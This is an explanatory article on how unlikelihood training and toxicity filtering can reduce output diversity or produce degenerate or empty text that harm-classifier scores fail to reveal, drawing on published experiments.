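# Diversity loss and degenerate text as hidden costs of unlikelihood training and data filtering

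## What the training objectives do and what a harm score cannot see

Diversity loss and degenerate text are two ways a language model's writing can get worse when its developers train it to write less harmful text. Language models learn from very large collections of documents, mostly from the web, that include insults, threats and slurs. Developers can remove harmful documents before training, or keep them and train the model to give harmful passages a low probability. To see whether either method worked, they usually have a classifier, a second program, score the model's outputs for harm. The score falls when the model has learned to write acceptable text, but also when it has begun to repeat itself, write nonsense, or write hardly anything.

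Developers commonly remove unwanted text from training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filtering of sexual content and personal data from the Beam model's training text. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most developers use simple filters that remove only a small amount of material, such as pages from particular web addresses or pages with explicit profanity. Some developers instead filter to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing text related to biological threats gave durable protection, but that removing toxic text gave no comparable protection.

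### Tokens, probabilities and standard training

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one. After "the cat sat on the", the token "mat" might get a probability of 0.3 and "floor" 0.15, with tens of thousands of other tokens sharing the rest. The model draws one token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

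Standard training, whose technical name is maximum likelihood, adjusts the model so that the tokens that really come next in the data receive high probability. For a document $x$ with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, training raises the sum

$$L_{\text{standard}}(x) = \log p(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p(x_j \mid x_{<j}),$$

where $x_{<j}$ stands for everything before token $j$. Each logarithm is zero when the model was certain of the right token and grows more negative as the probability shrinks. (Many papers put a minus sign in front, call the result the loss, and lower it.) An insult and a recipe enter this sum on the same terms, so the model learns to produce both.

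The same sum gives perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model:

$$\text{perplexity}(x) = \exp\Bigl(-\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_{j} \log p(x_j \mid x_{<j})\Bigr).$$

If a model gives every token of a text a probability of one in twenty, the text's perplexity is 20. Lower perplexity on human writing means that the model predicts it better, but lower is not always better for text that a model has written itself. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) argued in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that generated text should have a perplexity close to that of human text, because text far below that level tends to be monotonous and to repeat in loops.

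Entropy, $H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$, measures how widely a probability distribution is spread over tokens $v$. It is zero if one token has all the probability and highest if all tokens are equally likely. Researchers also compute it from the word frequencies in a pool of outputs, where a low value means that the model relies on a few words.

### Filtering and unlikelihood training

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared six training objectives and wrote the main alternatives to standard training in one notation. They split each document into passages $x^1, x^2, \dots$ (sentences, in ordinary prose) and gave each passage a score $R(x^i)$, with higher scores for more acceptable passages. For toxic language, $R$ is minus the probability of toxicity according to a classifier, so a clean sentence scores near 0 and a highly toxic one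 near −1.

Filtering is standard training with a condition attached:

$$L_{\text{filter}}(x) = \begin{cases} \log p(x) & \text{if the average of } R(x^i) \text{ over the document exceeds } t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A document that contributes zero has no effect on the model, so it is effectively deleted. The developer chooses the threshold $t$; Korbak and colleagues set it at a percentile of the document scores in their data. Because the filter uses each document's average score, it can keep a long, otherwise clean article with one ugly sentence and remove a news report that quotes abuse at length. Korbak and colleagues held the total amount of training fixed, so their filtered model trained on the remaining documents more than once.

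Unlikelihood training keeps every document and treats its passages differently:

$$L_{\text{unlikelihood}}(x) = \sum_{i:\,R(x^i) > t} \log p(x^i \mid x^{<i}) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{i:\,R(x^i) \le t}\; \sum_{j} \log\bigl(1 - p(x^i_j \mid \text{all earlier tokens})\bigr).$$

The first part is standard training on the acceptable passages. The second part has a term, $\log(1 - p)$, for each token in the unacceptable passages, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token. The term is about −0.69 when $p$ is 0.5 and about −0.01 when $p$ is 0.01, so training pushes $p$ down, but lowering it further makes little difference once it is small. The weight of this penalty is set by $\alpha$. Because $1 - p$ is the combined probability of all the other tokens in the vocabulary, the penalty shrinks by the same amount whether the probability taken from the unwanted token goes to sensible tokens or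 not.

Oddly, given the worry about repetition, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) devised the penalty to cure repetitive text. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, they penalised tokens that had already occurred in the passage. Later work applied the same term to harmful content. Recently, in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) applied it to Reddit sentences that a classifier had marked as almost certainly toxic, while training on the surrounding text in the standard way.

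Gradient ascent is a cruder method that directly lowers $\log p$ of the unwanted text. Unlikelihood training pushes a token's raw score down in proportion to $p$, so the push fades as the token becomes improbable, whereas gradient ascent pushes in proportion to $1 - p$ and is strongest when the token's probability is already near zero. Because $\log p$ has no lower bound, the gradient ascent objective also has no minimum at which training would settle.

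Conditional training instead trains the model on all the text, with a "good" or "bad" label before each passage. Users then prompt the model with the "good" label.

### Where the harm score comes from

A harm classifier is a model, usually trained on comments that people labelled as toxic or not, that gives a short text a score between 0 and 1. To grade a language model, researchers have it write many texts, score each one with the classifier, and report either the average score or the share of texts above a cut-off. Korbak and colleagues averaged the scores of 4,096 samples that the model wrote without a prompt. Prompts make the test harder. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had their models continue each of a set of statements about social groups 25 times, for up to 20 tokens, and counted how often at least one of the 25 continuations scored above 0.5. This count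 depends on the worst of the 25 continuations, so it is much higher than an average would be.

The best-known classifier is Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one rude or unreasonable enough that other people would probably leave the conversation. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service and found that its scores are easy to misread. A text that scores 0.8 is not necessarily twice as harmful as one that scores 0.4, and the score does not mean that eight in ten readers would object to it. The service also processes only the first 501 characters of a text. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, it will close on December 31, 2026, after which nobody will be able to recompute the scores in older papers.

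A more serious problem for comparing training methods is that the same classifier is often used both to filter the training data and to evaluate the finished model. Hartmann and colleagues counted 29 papers that used Perspective to filter training data and 61 that used it to grade or audit language models, and they argue that using one tool for both rewards its errors. Korbak and colleagues likewise used a single open-source classifier, Detoxify, to score the training passages and the finished models. Text that Detoxify misclassifies as harmless then stays in the training data and counts in the model's favour in the final evaluation. DeepMind (2021) also found that classifier scores agreed well with human ratings on text with high scores, but that this agreement disappeared as the researchers applied stronger measures against toxicity.

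Even an error-free classifier scores one text at a time, so it cannot detect that the previous thousand texts were nearly the same. Because its training labels concern rudeness and abuse, it would also give a low harm score to a text that is polite but meaningless.

### Temperature and top-p

What a model writes depends on its probabilities and also on the rule for drawing from them. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. Most experiments draw at random instead, with two adjustments. Temperature divides the raw scores $u$ by a number $T$ before they become probabilities:

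$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(u_v / T)}{\sum_{w} \exp(u_w / T)}.$$

A temperature below 1 favours tokens that were already probable. Top-p (nucleus) sampling, introduced by Holtzman and colleagues, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, discards the others and rescales the remaining probabilities.

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. At a temperature of 0.7, these become about 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05. With top-p at 0.9, the first two tokens together pass the limit, so the third drops out, and the model samples from the first two with probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27. Korbak and colleagues used these settings for their harm scores. If the third token were a slur, it could not appear at that point in the sampled text, even though its original probability was 0.10. Harm scores and measures of output diversity therefore depend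 on the decoding settings as well as the model, and tighter settings can lower both without any change in the model.

### Alike, looping or senseless

Low diversity is visible only across many outputs. For example, a model asked for a hundred stories might return a hundred accounts of a pleasant walk in the park. Each may be well written, and a reader who saw only one would notice nothing wrong.

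Degeneration, by contrast, is visible in a single output because the text repeats itself. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) collects examples from recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which repeated phrases such as "You're welcome!" and "Have a fantastic day!" A page of these phrases would pass a toxicity test. Standard training does not prevent looping. Welleck and colleagues found that 43 percent of the word sequences in a conventionally trained model's greedy continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5 percent in human text.

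Text can be nonsense without being repetitive. When Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, continue a news story about stranded whales using unrestricted sampling, it produced the phrase "a major white-bat and umidauda migration across Australia". Such text is full of rare and invented words, so it will score as varied on a measure that counts different words.

A model can have any of these problems without the others. If it loops on a different phrase in each sample, its text is degenerate but its samples still differ from one another. It can also lose diversity without degenerating, by producing the same well-written paragraph every time. Korbak and colleagues therefore measured entropy across samples separately from the share of distinct tokens within each sample, because they expected that training a model towards human preferences could reduce either.

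### A model that prints nothing

A model that answers every prompt with blank space has a flagged-output rate of zero, so no useful model can beat it on that measure. Empty output can occur even without safety training. Holtzman and colleagues found that when they searched widely enough for GPT-2's most probable continuation, the model stopped immediately without writing anything. Some test designs exclude empty outputs, such as that of Korbak and colleagues, who required samples of at least ten tokens, but ten line breaks would still meet that requirement.

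Training can also push a model towards harmless text that is wordy but says little. In an experiment in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025), a model trained against a toxicity classifier, with nothing in the objective to preserve fluency, ended up repeating neutral descriptive words. Its outputs became much more diverse when the objective included a KL penalty, which penalizes departures from the original model's probabilities.

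Shao and colleagues rewrote hateful posts in milder language and trained GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, on the result. This method is related to filtering, but it keeps the documents in altered form. For the kinds of toxicity the rewriting covered, the share of prompts that drew at least one toxic continuation fell from 0.54 to 0.18. Empty outputs rose from 723 to 1,073 out of 63,625, and outputs of one to ten tokens rose from 2,182 to 4,713. The empty outputs are still less than 2 percent of the total, far too few to explain the fall in toxicity. But the variety of two-word sequences (distinct-2) also dropped by about half, from 0.43 to 0.22. Shao and colleagues attribute this to a more moderate vocabulary and found no collapse of the model's writing, though they concede that stronger detoxification can make outputs more conservative and template-like. The harm score would have fallen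 whether the vocabulary became more moderate or the writing got worse. For this and similar results, it remains unclear how much of the measured gain in safety came from duller, broken or missing text, and which other measurements would show this.

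## How unlikelihood training can damage a model's text

Unlikelihood training was originally meant to reduce repetition in generated text, and it worked. Welleck and colleagues trained a language model on Wikipedia articles, gave it 50 words of an article and had it write the next 100 with greedy decoding. They measured repetition with seq-rep-4, the share of four-word sequences in a continuation that duplicate an earlier one. The conventionally trained model scored 0.442, compared with 0.006 for human text.

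They applied the penalty in two ways. Their token-level loss uses real articles. At each position, it rewards the actual next word and penalises the other words that have already appeared. This brought seq-rep-4 down to 0.283. Their sequence-level loss has the model continue a passage, then penalises every word in its continuation that belongs to a repeated sequence. After 1,500 further updates that mixed the two losses, seq-rep-4 was 0.058. The continuations also used 15,400 different words instead of 10,800, while perplexity on real articles rose only from 25.6 to 26.7.

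So the penalty does not in itself make a model repeat, but the conditions were favourable. In the token-level loss, each position with a penalty also had a correct word to reward. The sequence-level loss had no correct word, but it supplied only about half of the updates in its phase of training, and the penalty vanished wherever the model stopped repeating itself. By contrast, unlikelihood training on a harmful passage penalizes every token and rewards no alternative.

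### Where the lost probability goes

A model's probabilities have to add up to one, so whatever the penalised token loses, other tokens gain. The gradient of the penalty term shows which ones. Let $c$ be the penalised token, $v$ any other token, and $u$ the raw scores. Raising $u_c$ slightly increases $p_c$ at the rate $p_c(1-p_c)$, and raising $u_v$ decreases $p_c$ at the rate $p_c\,p_v$. The term $\log(1-p_c)$ in turn changes by $-1/(1-p_c)$ for each unit of change in $p_c$. Multiplying these rates gives

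$$\frac{\partial \log(1-p_c)}{\partial u_c} = -p_c, \qquad \frac{\partial \log(1-p_c)}{\partial u_v} = \frac{p_c\,p_v}{1-p_c}.$$

Each gradient step lowers the penalised token's raw score by an amount proportional to that token's probability. It raises the other tokens' raw scores by the same total amount, divided in proportion to their existing probabilities, so the most probable alternative gets the largest increase.

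Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and training penalises the first with a step size of 1. Its raw score falls by 0.50, and the others rise by 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The table shows the probabilities after one such step and after five. The last column adds a reward for token C, as if C were the correct next word in the token-level loss of Welleck and colleagues.

| Token | Start | Penalty on A, one step | Penalty on A, five steps | Penalty on A and reward for C, one step |
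|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

At the start, B has 60 percent of the probability not assigned to A. Deleting A and rescaling the rest would leave that share at 60 percent, but the penalty raises it to 64 percent after one step and 73 percent after five. The penalty removes the unwanted token and also shifts the remaining probability towards the model's next choice. With a reward for C, most of the freed probability goes to C, and the ratio of B to D stays the same.

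Entropy rises from 1.14 to 1.20 after the first step, because A was the most probable token and lowering its probability evens out the distribution. By the fifth step B dominates and entropy has fallen to 1.00. A penalty can therefore widen or narrow a model's choices, depending on how probable the penalised token is at the time.

This arithmetic assumes training can set the four raw scores directly. In a real model, the scores all depend on the same parameters, so an update for one passage also changes the predictions for others, and the standard training on acceptable passages counteracts the penalty. The example shows which way the penalty pushes the scores at one position, but not how much diversity a finished model will lose.

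Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls this concentration the "squeezing effect" and attributes it to gradient ascent applied in the wrong circumstances. It has drawn the most attention in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), DPO lowers the probability of every answer except the one the model was already most confident in, and often even the preferred answer becomes less likely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images as well as text, attributes the problem to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model could already tell apart from the good ones. The model has little left to learn from these answers, but training still pushes against them hard enough to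 disturb everything else.

### Gradient ascent and collapse

Unlikelihood training largely avoids the trouble with easy negatives because its updates shrink as the penalised token becomes less probable. Gradient ascent lowers that token's raw score by $1-p_c$ and raises every other score by $p_v$, so its updates grow instead. The two methods make the same update when the token's probability is 0.50, and at lower probabilities unlikelihood training makes the smaller one.

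If A's probability has already fallen to 0.01, and B, C and D share the rest in the proportions 60, 30 and 10, one more unlikelihood step leaves B's share at 60 percent, to the nearest whole number. One more step of gradient ascent raises it to 68 percent, even though A had very little probability left to remove. As training continues, gradient ascent keeps sharpening the distribution for as long as the unwanted text remains in the training data.

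In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) taught Meta's chat model Llama-2-7B-chat the biographies of 200 invented authors, then tried to make it forget some of them. When they used gradient ascent, which lowers the probability of the unwanted text, the model's general performance quickly dropped to zero and its answers turned into gibberish. They call this catastrophic collapse. When the task was to forget 1 percent of the authors, forgetting was best after six updates and then deteriorated sharply. Adding standard training on the remaining authors did not prevent this. Stopping early would help, but they found no pattern in when to stop.

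Their remedy, negative preference optimization, multiplies the gradient-ascent push for each answer by a weight,

$$W = \frac{2\,p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta} + p_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model now gives to the whole answer, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability before the forgetting began, and $\beta$ is a setting that the developer chooses. The weight starts at 1. With $\beta = 1$, it has fallen to about 0.02 by the time the answer is a hundred times less likely than it was. In a simplified classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient ascent moves the model away from its starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while their method moves it only in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

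Gibberish after gradient ascent is therefore weak evidence against unlikelihood training, whose push also fades. Another of their results is more relevant. When they gave more weight to the standard training that ran alongside the forgetting, the model kept more of its general ability and, up to a point, also forgot better. They suspect that the standard training preserves sentence patterns while the penalty removes particular facts. If so, the ordinary half of the unlikelihood objective is largely what keeps a model fluent, and $\alpha$, which sets the balance between the two halves, matters a great deal.

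### Ordinary words and misjudged sentences

The unlikelihood push has the opposite weakness, because it is strongest on tokens to which the model assigns high probability. In an insult that contains the phrase "a waste of space", for example, the model might give "waste" a probability of 0.02, since many other words could have stood there, and "of" a probability of 0.90. Training would then push "of" down 45 times as hard as "waste", even though "of" is harmless.

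*Negative Self-Distillation* (Pei, Wei and colleagues, 2026) objects that the plain unlikelihood loss penalizes most heavily the tokens that hold sentences together, because tokens with a probability above 0.9 are mostly punctuation, prepositions and parts of fixed expressions. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches one. The paper says the gradient does too, but the derivation in its appendix shows that the gradient on the token's raw score has size $p$ times a weight that is at most one, so the pressure on these tokens, though strong and misdirected, can never exceed one.

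How much unlikelihood training harms a model's text depends on whether the model can confine the penalty to harmful contexts. Acceptable passages about recycling still train the model to predict "of" after "waste". If the preceding text makes harmful passages easy to recognise, the model can lower the probability of "of" there and keep it everywhere else. The penalty is likely to affect harmless passages too if they share the same slang, spelling and subjects as the harmful ones.

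Classifier errors make the spill-over worse. A filter that wrongly flags a harmless document removes one document among millions, but unlikelihood training on a wrongly flagged sentence teaches the model to avoid each word in it. Wang and colleagues first tried penalising even "possibly toxic" Reddit sentences, those with classifier scores from 0.0001 to 0.99. The model got slightly worse, which they attributed to the number of normal sentences in that range. In their main experiment they penalised only sentences that scored above 0.99.

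### A measured cost on Reddit text

That experiment measured the side effects directly. Wang and colleagues took OLMo 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and repeated the last stretch of its training, about 4 billion tokens. They replaced part of the data with 212 million tokens from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. Only 34 million of these tokens, less than 1 percent of the 4 billion, belonged to sentences above the 0.99 threshold. They tested both the unlikelihood penalty and masking, which keeps the toxic sentences as context but neither rewards nor penalizes the model for predicting them. They ran each method three times and then measured perplexity on harmless Reddit text and on general text that the models had not seen.

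| Treatment of the Reddit documents | Perplexity, harmless Reddit text | Perplexity, general text |
|---|---|---|
| Left out (original OLMo 1B) | 18.78 | not reported |
| Non-toxic sentences only | 17.19 | 10.82 |
| Standard training on everything | 17.41 | 10.83 |
| Toxic sentences masked | 17.14 | 10.82 |
| Clearly toxic sentences penalised | 17.91 | 10.83 |

The methods did not differ on general text, but on harmless Reddit text the model with the penalty had a perplexity of 17.91, against 17.14 for the model with masking. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty shifted the model away from anything resembling Reddit. They warn that the model may write less coherent harmless text in domains where harmful text is common, and they recommend masking for those domains.

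The gap of 0.77 somewhat overstates the effect of the penalty, because the masked model also skipped the 81 million possibly toxic tokens, whereas the penalised model trained on them in the standard way. The model that had standard training on everything is a closer match, since it differs from the penalised model only in its treatment of the 34 million clearly toxic tokens. Its score was 17.41, which makes the gap 0.50. This is still well beyond the variation between runs, and it is notable for a penalty on so small a part of the data. However, the penalised model predicted harmless Reddit text better than the original OLMo, which had no Reddit documents added.

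Perplexity on human writing also doesn't measure the quality of the model's own writing. A model can predict Reddit comments a little less well and still write varied, fluent ones. Wang and colleagues reported no measure of diversity or repetition, so their experiment shows a local loss of predictive ability but doesn't establish whether the model's output became duller or broken.

In a second experiment, the penalty did no visible harm compared with masking. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on biographies of invented authors and penalised only the authors' names. The model then gave a name in 1.5 percent of its answers, compared with 34.3 percent after standard training, and used "he" or "she" instead. It answered 22.3 percent of the questions fully correctly, compared with 20.8 percent for a model trained with the names masked. The labels in this experiment covered only the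 unwanted words, so the model still learned to produce the other words in the same sentence, whereas the labels in the Reddit experiment applied to whole sentences.

### Reasoning models trained only on their mistakes

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained only with penalties did not lose diversity quickly, although it should have if penalties concentrate probability on the leading alternative. They had a model attempt each of 7,500 mathematics problems eight times per round while a program checked the final answers. One version of the training only rewarded correct solutions, and another only penalised wrong ones.

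They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, on problems from the MATH benchmark. They measured Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. With a large $k$, a model scores well if it can reach the right answer by some route, even an improbable one.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 63.2 | 96.9 |
| Rewards only | 74.1 | 91.2 |
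| Penalties only | 75.7 | 96.9 |

Both versions made the model much more accurate on a single attempt. Rewards alone cost it some problems that it could previously solve within 256 attempts, while penalties alone cost it none. Entropy fell steeply with rewards and stayed close to the original level with penalties. (All the training runs included a small bonus for entropy, but the model trained on rewards received it too, so the bonus cannot explain the difference.)

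Zhu and colleagues derived much the same redistribution as in the four-token example, with a penalised token's probability passing to the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities. They count this as an advantage because the alternatives the model already rated most likely gain the most. Those who worry about squeezing agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether the model's next choice is a good one. When a capable mathematics model writes a wrong number, its second choice may well be the right number, but the second choice of a model that has learned to continue an insult may be another insult, or a bland phrase that fits almost anywhere.

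The source of the penalised text matters even more. Zhu and colleagues penalised solutions that the model had just written. Each penalty resembles gradient ascent, with a push of about $1-p$, but tokens that the model seldom writes are seldom penalised. The average push is therefore proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is small for rare tokens and also for near-certain ones such as punctuation. The penalties for a problem also stop once the model solves it reliably. Unlikelihood training on a fixed collection of harmful documents has neither safeguard for common words. It keeps penalising the documents whether or not the model would ever have written them, and "of" receives nearly the full push each time. The sequence-level loss of Welleck and colleagues, which also preserved variety, was likewise applied to the model's own output.

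Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested the role of token probability by strengthening the penalty on selected tokens of wrong solutions. Stronger penalties on high-probability tokens raised the model's entropy, and stronger penalties on low-probability tokens reduced it. The four-token example shows the same pattern, since entropy rises while A is the most likely token and falls after B becomes more likely than A. A penalty on harmful text could therefore make a model's output more varied at first and less varied later, and a measurement taken early in training might miss the loss of diversity.

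The favourable result was also hard to extend to other models. Tang and colleagues repeated the penalties-only training on three models, and only Qwen2.5-Math-7B performed as well at Pass@32 as it did with a method using both rewards and penalties. A version of Qwen distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got worse at reasoning. Qwen3-8B-Base, a general model, began to produce strings of garbled characters. The penalties kept moving probability away from its likely tokens, the reverse of squeezing, until the model produced irrelevant ones.

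*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5-7B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and logic puzzles. Training on wrong answers alone helped mainly where the model was already good at the task. Elsewhere it still steadied entropy but did not reliably improve accuracy. Zhu and colleagues also saw performance decline after hundreds of updates with penalties alone. The decline did not occur when they added rewards at a tenth of the normal strength, which again suggests that positive examples protect the model.

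Pass@k is a poor measure of how varied a model's writing is. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) note in *What pass@k Cannot Measure* that it depends only on how likely an attempt is to be correct, not on how much the correct attempts differ. A model that solves every problem with the same memorised wording would get a perfect score. In their experiment, a model trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, used a vocabulary that was 15 percent less diverse across its correct solutions than the comparison model's, yet neither model was consistently better at Pass@8 or Pass@32. The stable entropy that Zhu and colleagues observed is better evidence of diversity than their Pass@256 scores, but the garbled output of Qwen3-8B-Base shows that entropy should be paired with a check that the text makes sense.

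These studies show that penalties do not always narrow a model's output. They lend less support to unlikelihood training on harmful documents, which uses text from other writers, labels whole sentences, and usually runs for far more than a few hundred updates.

### Changing the penalty

Several repairs reduce the pressure on harmless tokens. The objectives differ chiefly in how hard they push down the raw score of a token with probability $p$:

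| Objective | Size of the push | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.50$ | $p = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | $1-p$ | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Unlikelihood training | $p$ | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Penalties on the model's own errors (average) | $p(1-p)$ | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Bounded unlikelihood, before gating | $p(1-p)/(2-p)^2$ | 0.002 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The last row shows the fix by Pei and colleagues. They pass the unlikelihood loss through a sigmoid, a function that flattens large values, so that the push is greatest at a probability of about two-thirds and almost disappears for near-certain tokens. They also add a gate that selects which tokens to penalise. The gate compares two predictions from a frozen copy of the original model, one made normally and one made under an instruction to reason carelessly. It penalises a token only if the careless instruction made it more likely, and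 in proportion to the increase. A comma that is equally probable in both cases is not penalised.

A similar gate for harmful text might compare predictions with and without an instruction to be abusive, which would single out "waste" and spare "of". Pei and colleagues tried the method only on mathematics, where it raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks by 2.3 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on the size of the model. Even there, the gate on average gave stylistic tokens about three times as much weight as tokens that mattered to the task, though a competing method gave them more than five times as much.

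The gate and the sigmoid were also not enough to keep training stable. When Pei and colleagues removed the third component, a KL penalty, the model drifted away from the original, and training collapsed after about 120 steps.

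## How filtering can narrow what a model writes

Filtering changes only which documents a model learns from. It doesn't directly lower the probability of any token the way an unlikelihood penalty does, so any narrowing in what the model writes must come from what the filter removes and what the developer trains on instead.

### A perfect filter

Suppose a filter removes every unacceptable text and nothing else, and standard training then reproduces the distribution of the remaining data exactly. Let $p(x)$ be the distribution that the model would have learned from all the data, and let $Z$ be the share of it that the filter accepts. The filtered model then has the distribution

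$$q(x) = \begin{cases} p(x)/Z & \text{if the filter accepts } x,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Every accepted text becomes more likely by the same factor, $1/Z$, so any two accepted texts keep their relative odds. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between them, is therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_x q(x) \log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} = -\log Z.$$

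Filtering out 1 percent of the data changes the model by a divergence of 0.01 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and filtering out 25 percent changes it by 0.29 nats. But the divergence measures only the size of the change, and a large change can make the model's output more diverse.

| Original topics | Removed | Entropy before | Entropy after | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight, equally likely | Two of them | 2.08 | 1.79 | 0.29 |
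| Four, with shares 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | The largest | 0.94 | 1.10 | 1.20 |

In the second case, one topic had crowded out the others, and three equally likely topics remain after its removal. More generally, if $r$ is the distribution of the removed text and $h(Z) = -Z\log Z - (1-Z)\log(1-Z)$, then

$$H(p) = h(Z) + Z\,H(q) + (1-Z)\,H(r).$$

Filtering therefore raises entropy when $H(q) - H(r)$ exceeds $h(Z)/(1-Z)$, which happens when the removed text was much less varied than the text that stayed. Removing thousands of copies of the same abusive spam would meet this condition, but removing the arguments on a large, profane forum might not.

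The same formula applies to each prompt separately, with $Z$ as the share of the original model's continuations that the filter would accept. The model moves by 0.11 nats on a prompt where the filter would accept 90 percent of continuations, and by 3.91 nats where it would accept 2 percent. If the filter has left nothing on a subject, $Z$ is zero and the formula is undefined. What the model writes then depends on how it generalises from other subjects. Diversity measured over all prompts can therefore stay high even when the model's writing on a few subjects has deteriorated badly.

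### Harmless text that goes with the harmful

Real filters make systematic mistakes. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven common filters on five samples of web pages from August 2024, each of about 100,000 documents. They counted how many mentions of named people each filter removed, and grouped the people by gender and origin. The "post-colonial" origin group covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

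| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
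| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The three toxicity classifiers removed less than 1 percent of the mentions in every group, too little to narrow a model's output much overall. The losses fell unevenly, however. The FastText classifier removed mentions of Western women three times as often as mentions of Western men. Among the terms that most often triggered the Hatebase list were "married to" and "of white", which turn up in plenty of harmless sentences. (Text in minority dialects is another known casualty of such filters.)

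The last two filters in the table target low quality rather than harm. They keep documents that resemble Wikipedia or pages that Reddit users recommended, and they remove far more text than any harm filter. They are also poor at removing harmful text. The OpenWebText filter kept 55 percent of all sentences but 69 percent of those that the harm filters had flagged. If a developer applies both kinds of filter and the model's output becomes narrower, the quality filter is the more likely cause.

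The filters also differ in what they flag as harmful. Profanity-check flagged only 36 percent of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged. Two developers who both report "toxicity filtering" may therefore have removed quite different text. Stranisci and Hardmeier trained no models, so their figures describe losses from the data, and a model's output might not shrink in the same proportions.

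A filter removes more harmless text when it deletes whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a proxy for dangerous subjects and tried to keep medical knowledge out of models while preserving biology. Their document classifier flagged 18 percent of a collection of educational web pages, but only about half of the tokens in those pages were medical. If the flagged pages were of average length, the filter removed non-medical text amounting to about 9 percent of the collection. It also missed a good deal of medical text. Only 23 percent of the pages contained no medical tokens, so a document filter would have had to delete the other 77 percent to remove them all.

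Token filtering either masks the loss on single medical tokens or replaces each one with a placeholder. In models of 521 million parameters, it made medical text just as hard to predict as document filtering did, with less damage to the prediction of biology papers.

A crude first pass has a similar drawback. *Deep Ignorance* describes a blocklist that flags any document with at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The blocklist alone removed 9.36 percent of documents from the data for the last phase of training. Using a classifier to check the flagged documents reduced that share to 4.96 percent, so by the classifier's standard nearly half of the blocklist's removals were mistakes. *Deep Ignorance* warns that removing so much data may change a model's behaviour in ways that standard benchmarks would not reveal.

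### Filling the gap with repeated or rewritten text

Filtering shrinks the training data, so if the developer keeps the amount of training fixed, the model sees some documents more than once. If the original plan was a single pass, the model sees each remaining document $1/Z$ times on average, where $Z$ is the fraction of the data the filter keeps. The *Deep Ignorance* models were trained on 550 billion tokens with or without filtering. Their strongest filter removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main phase, which meant about 1.09 passes over the rest. A filter that removed half the data would require two passes, and one that removed 90 percent would require ten.

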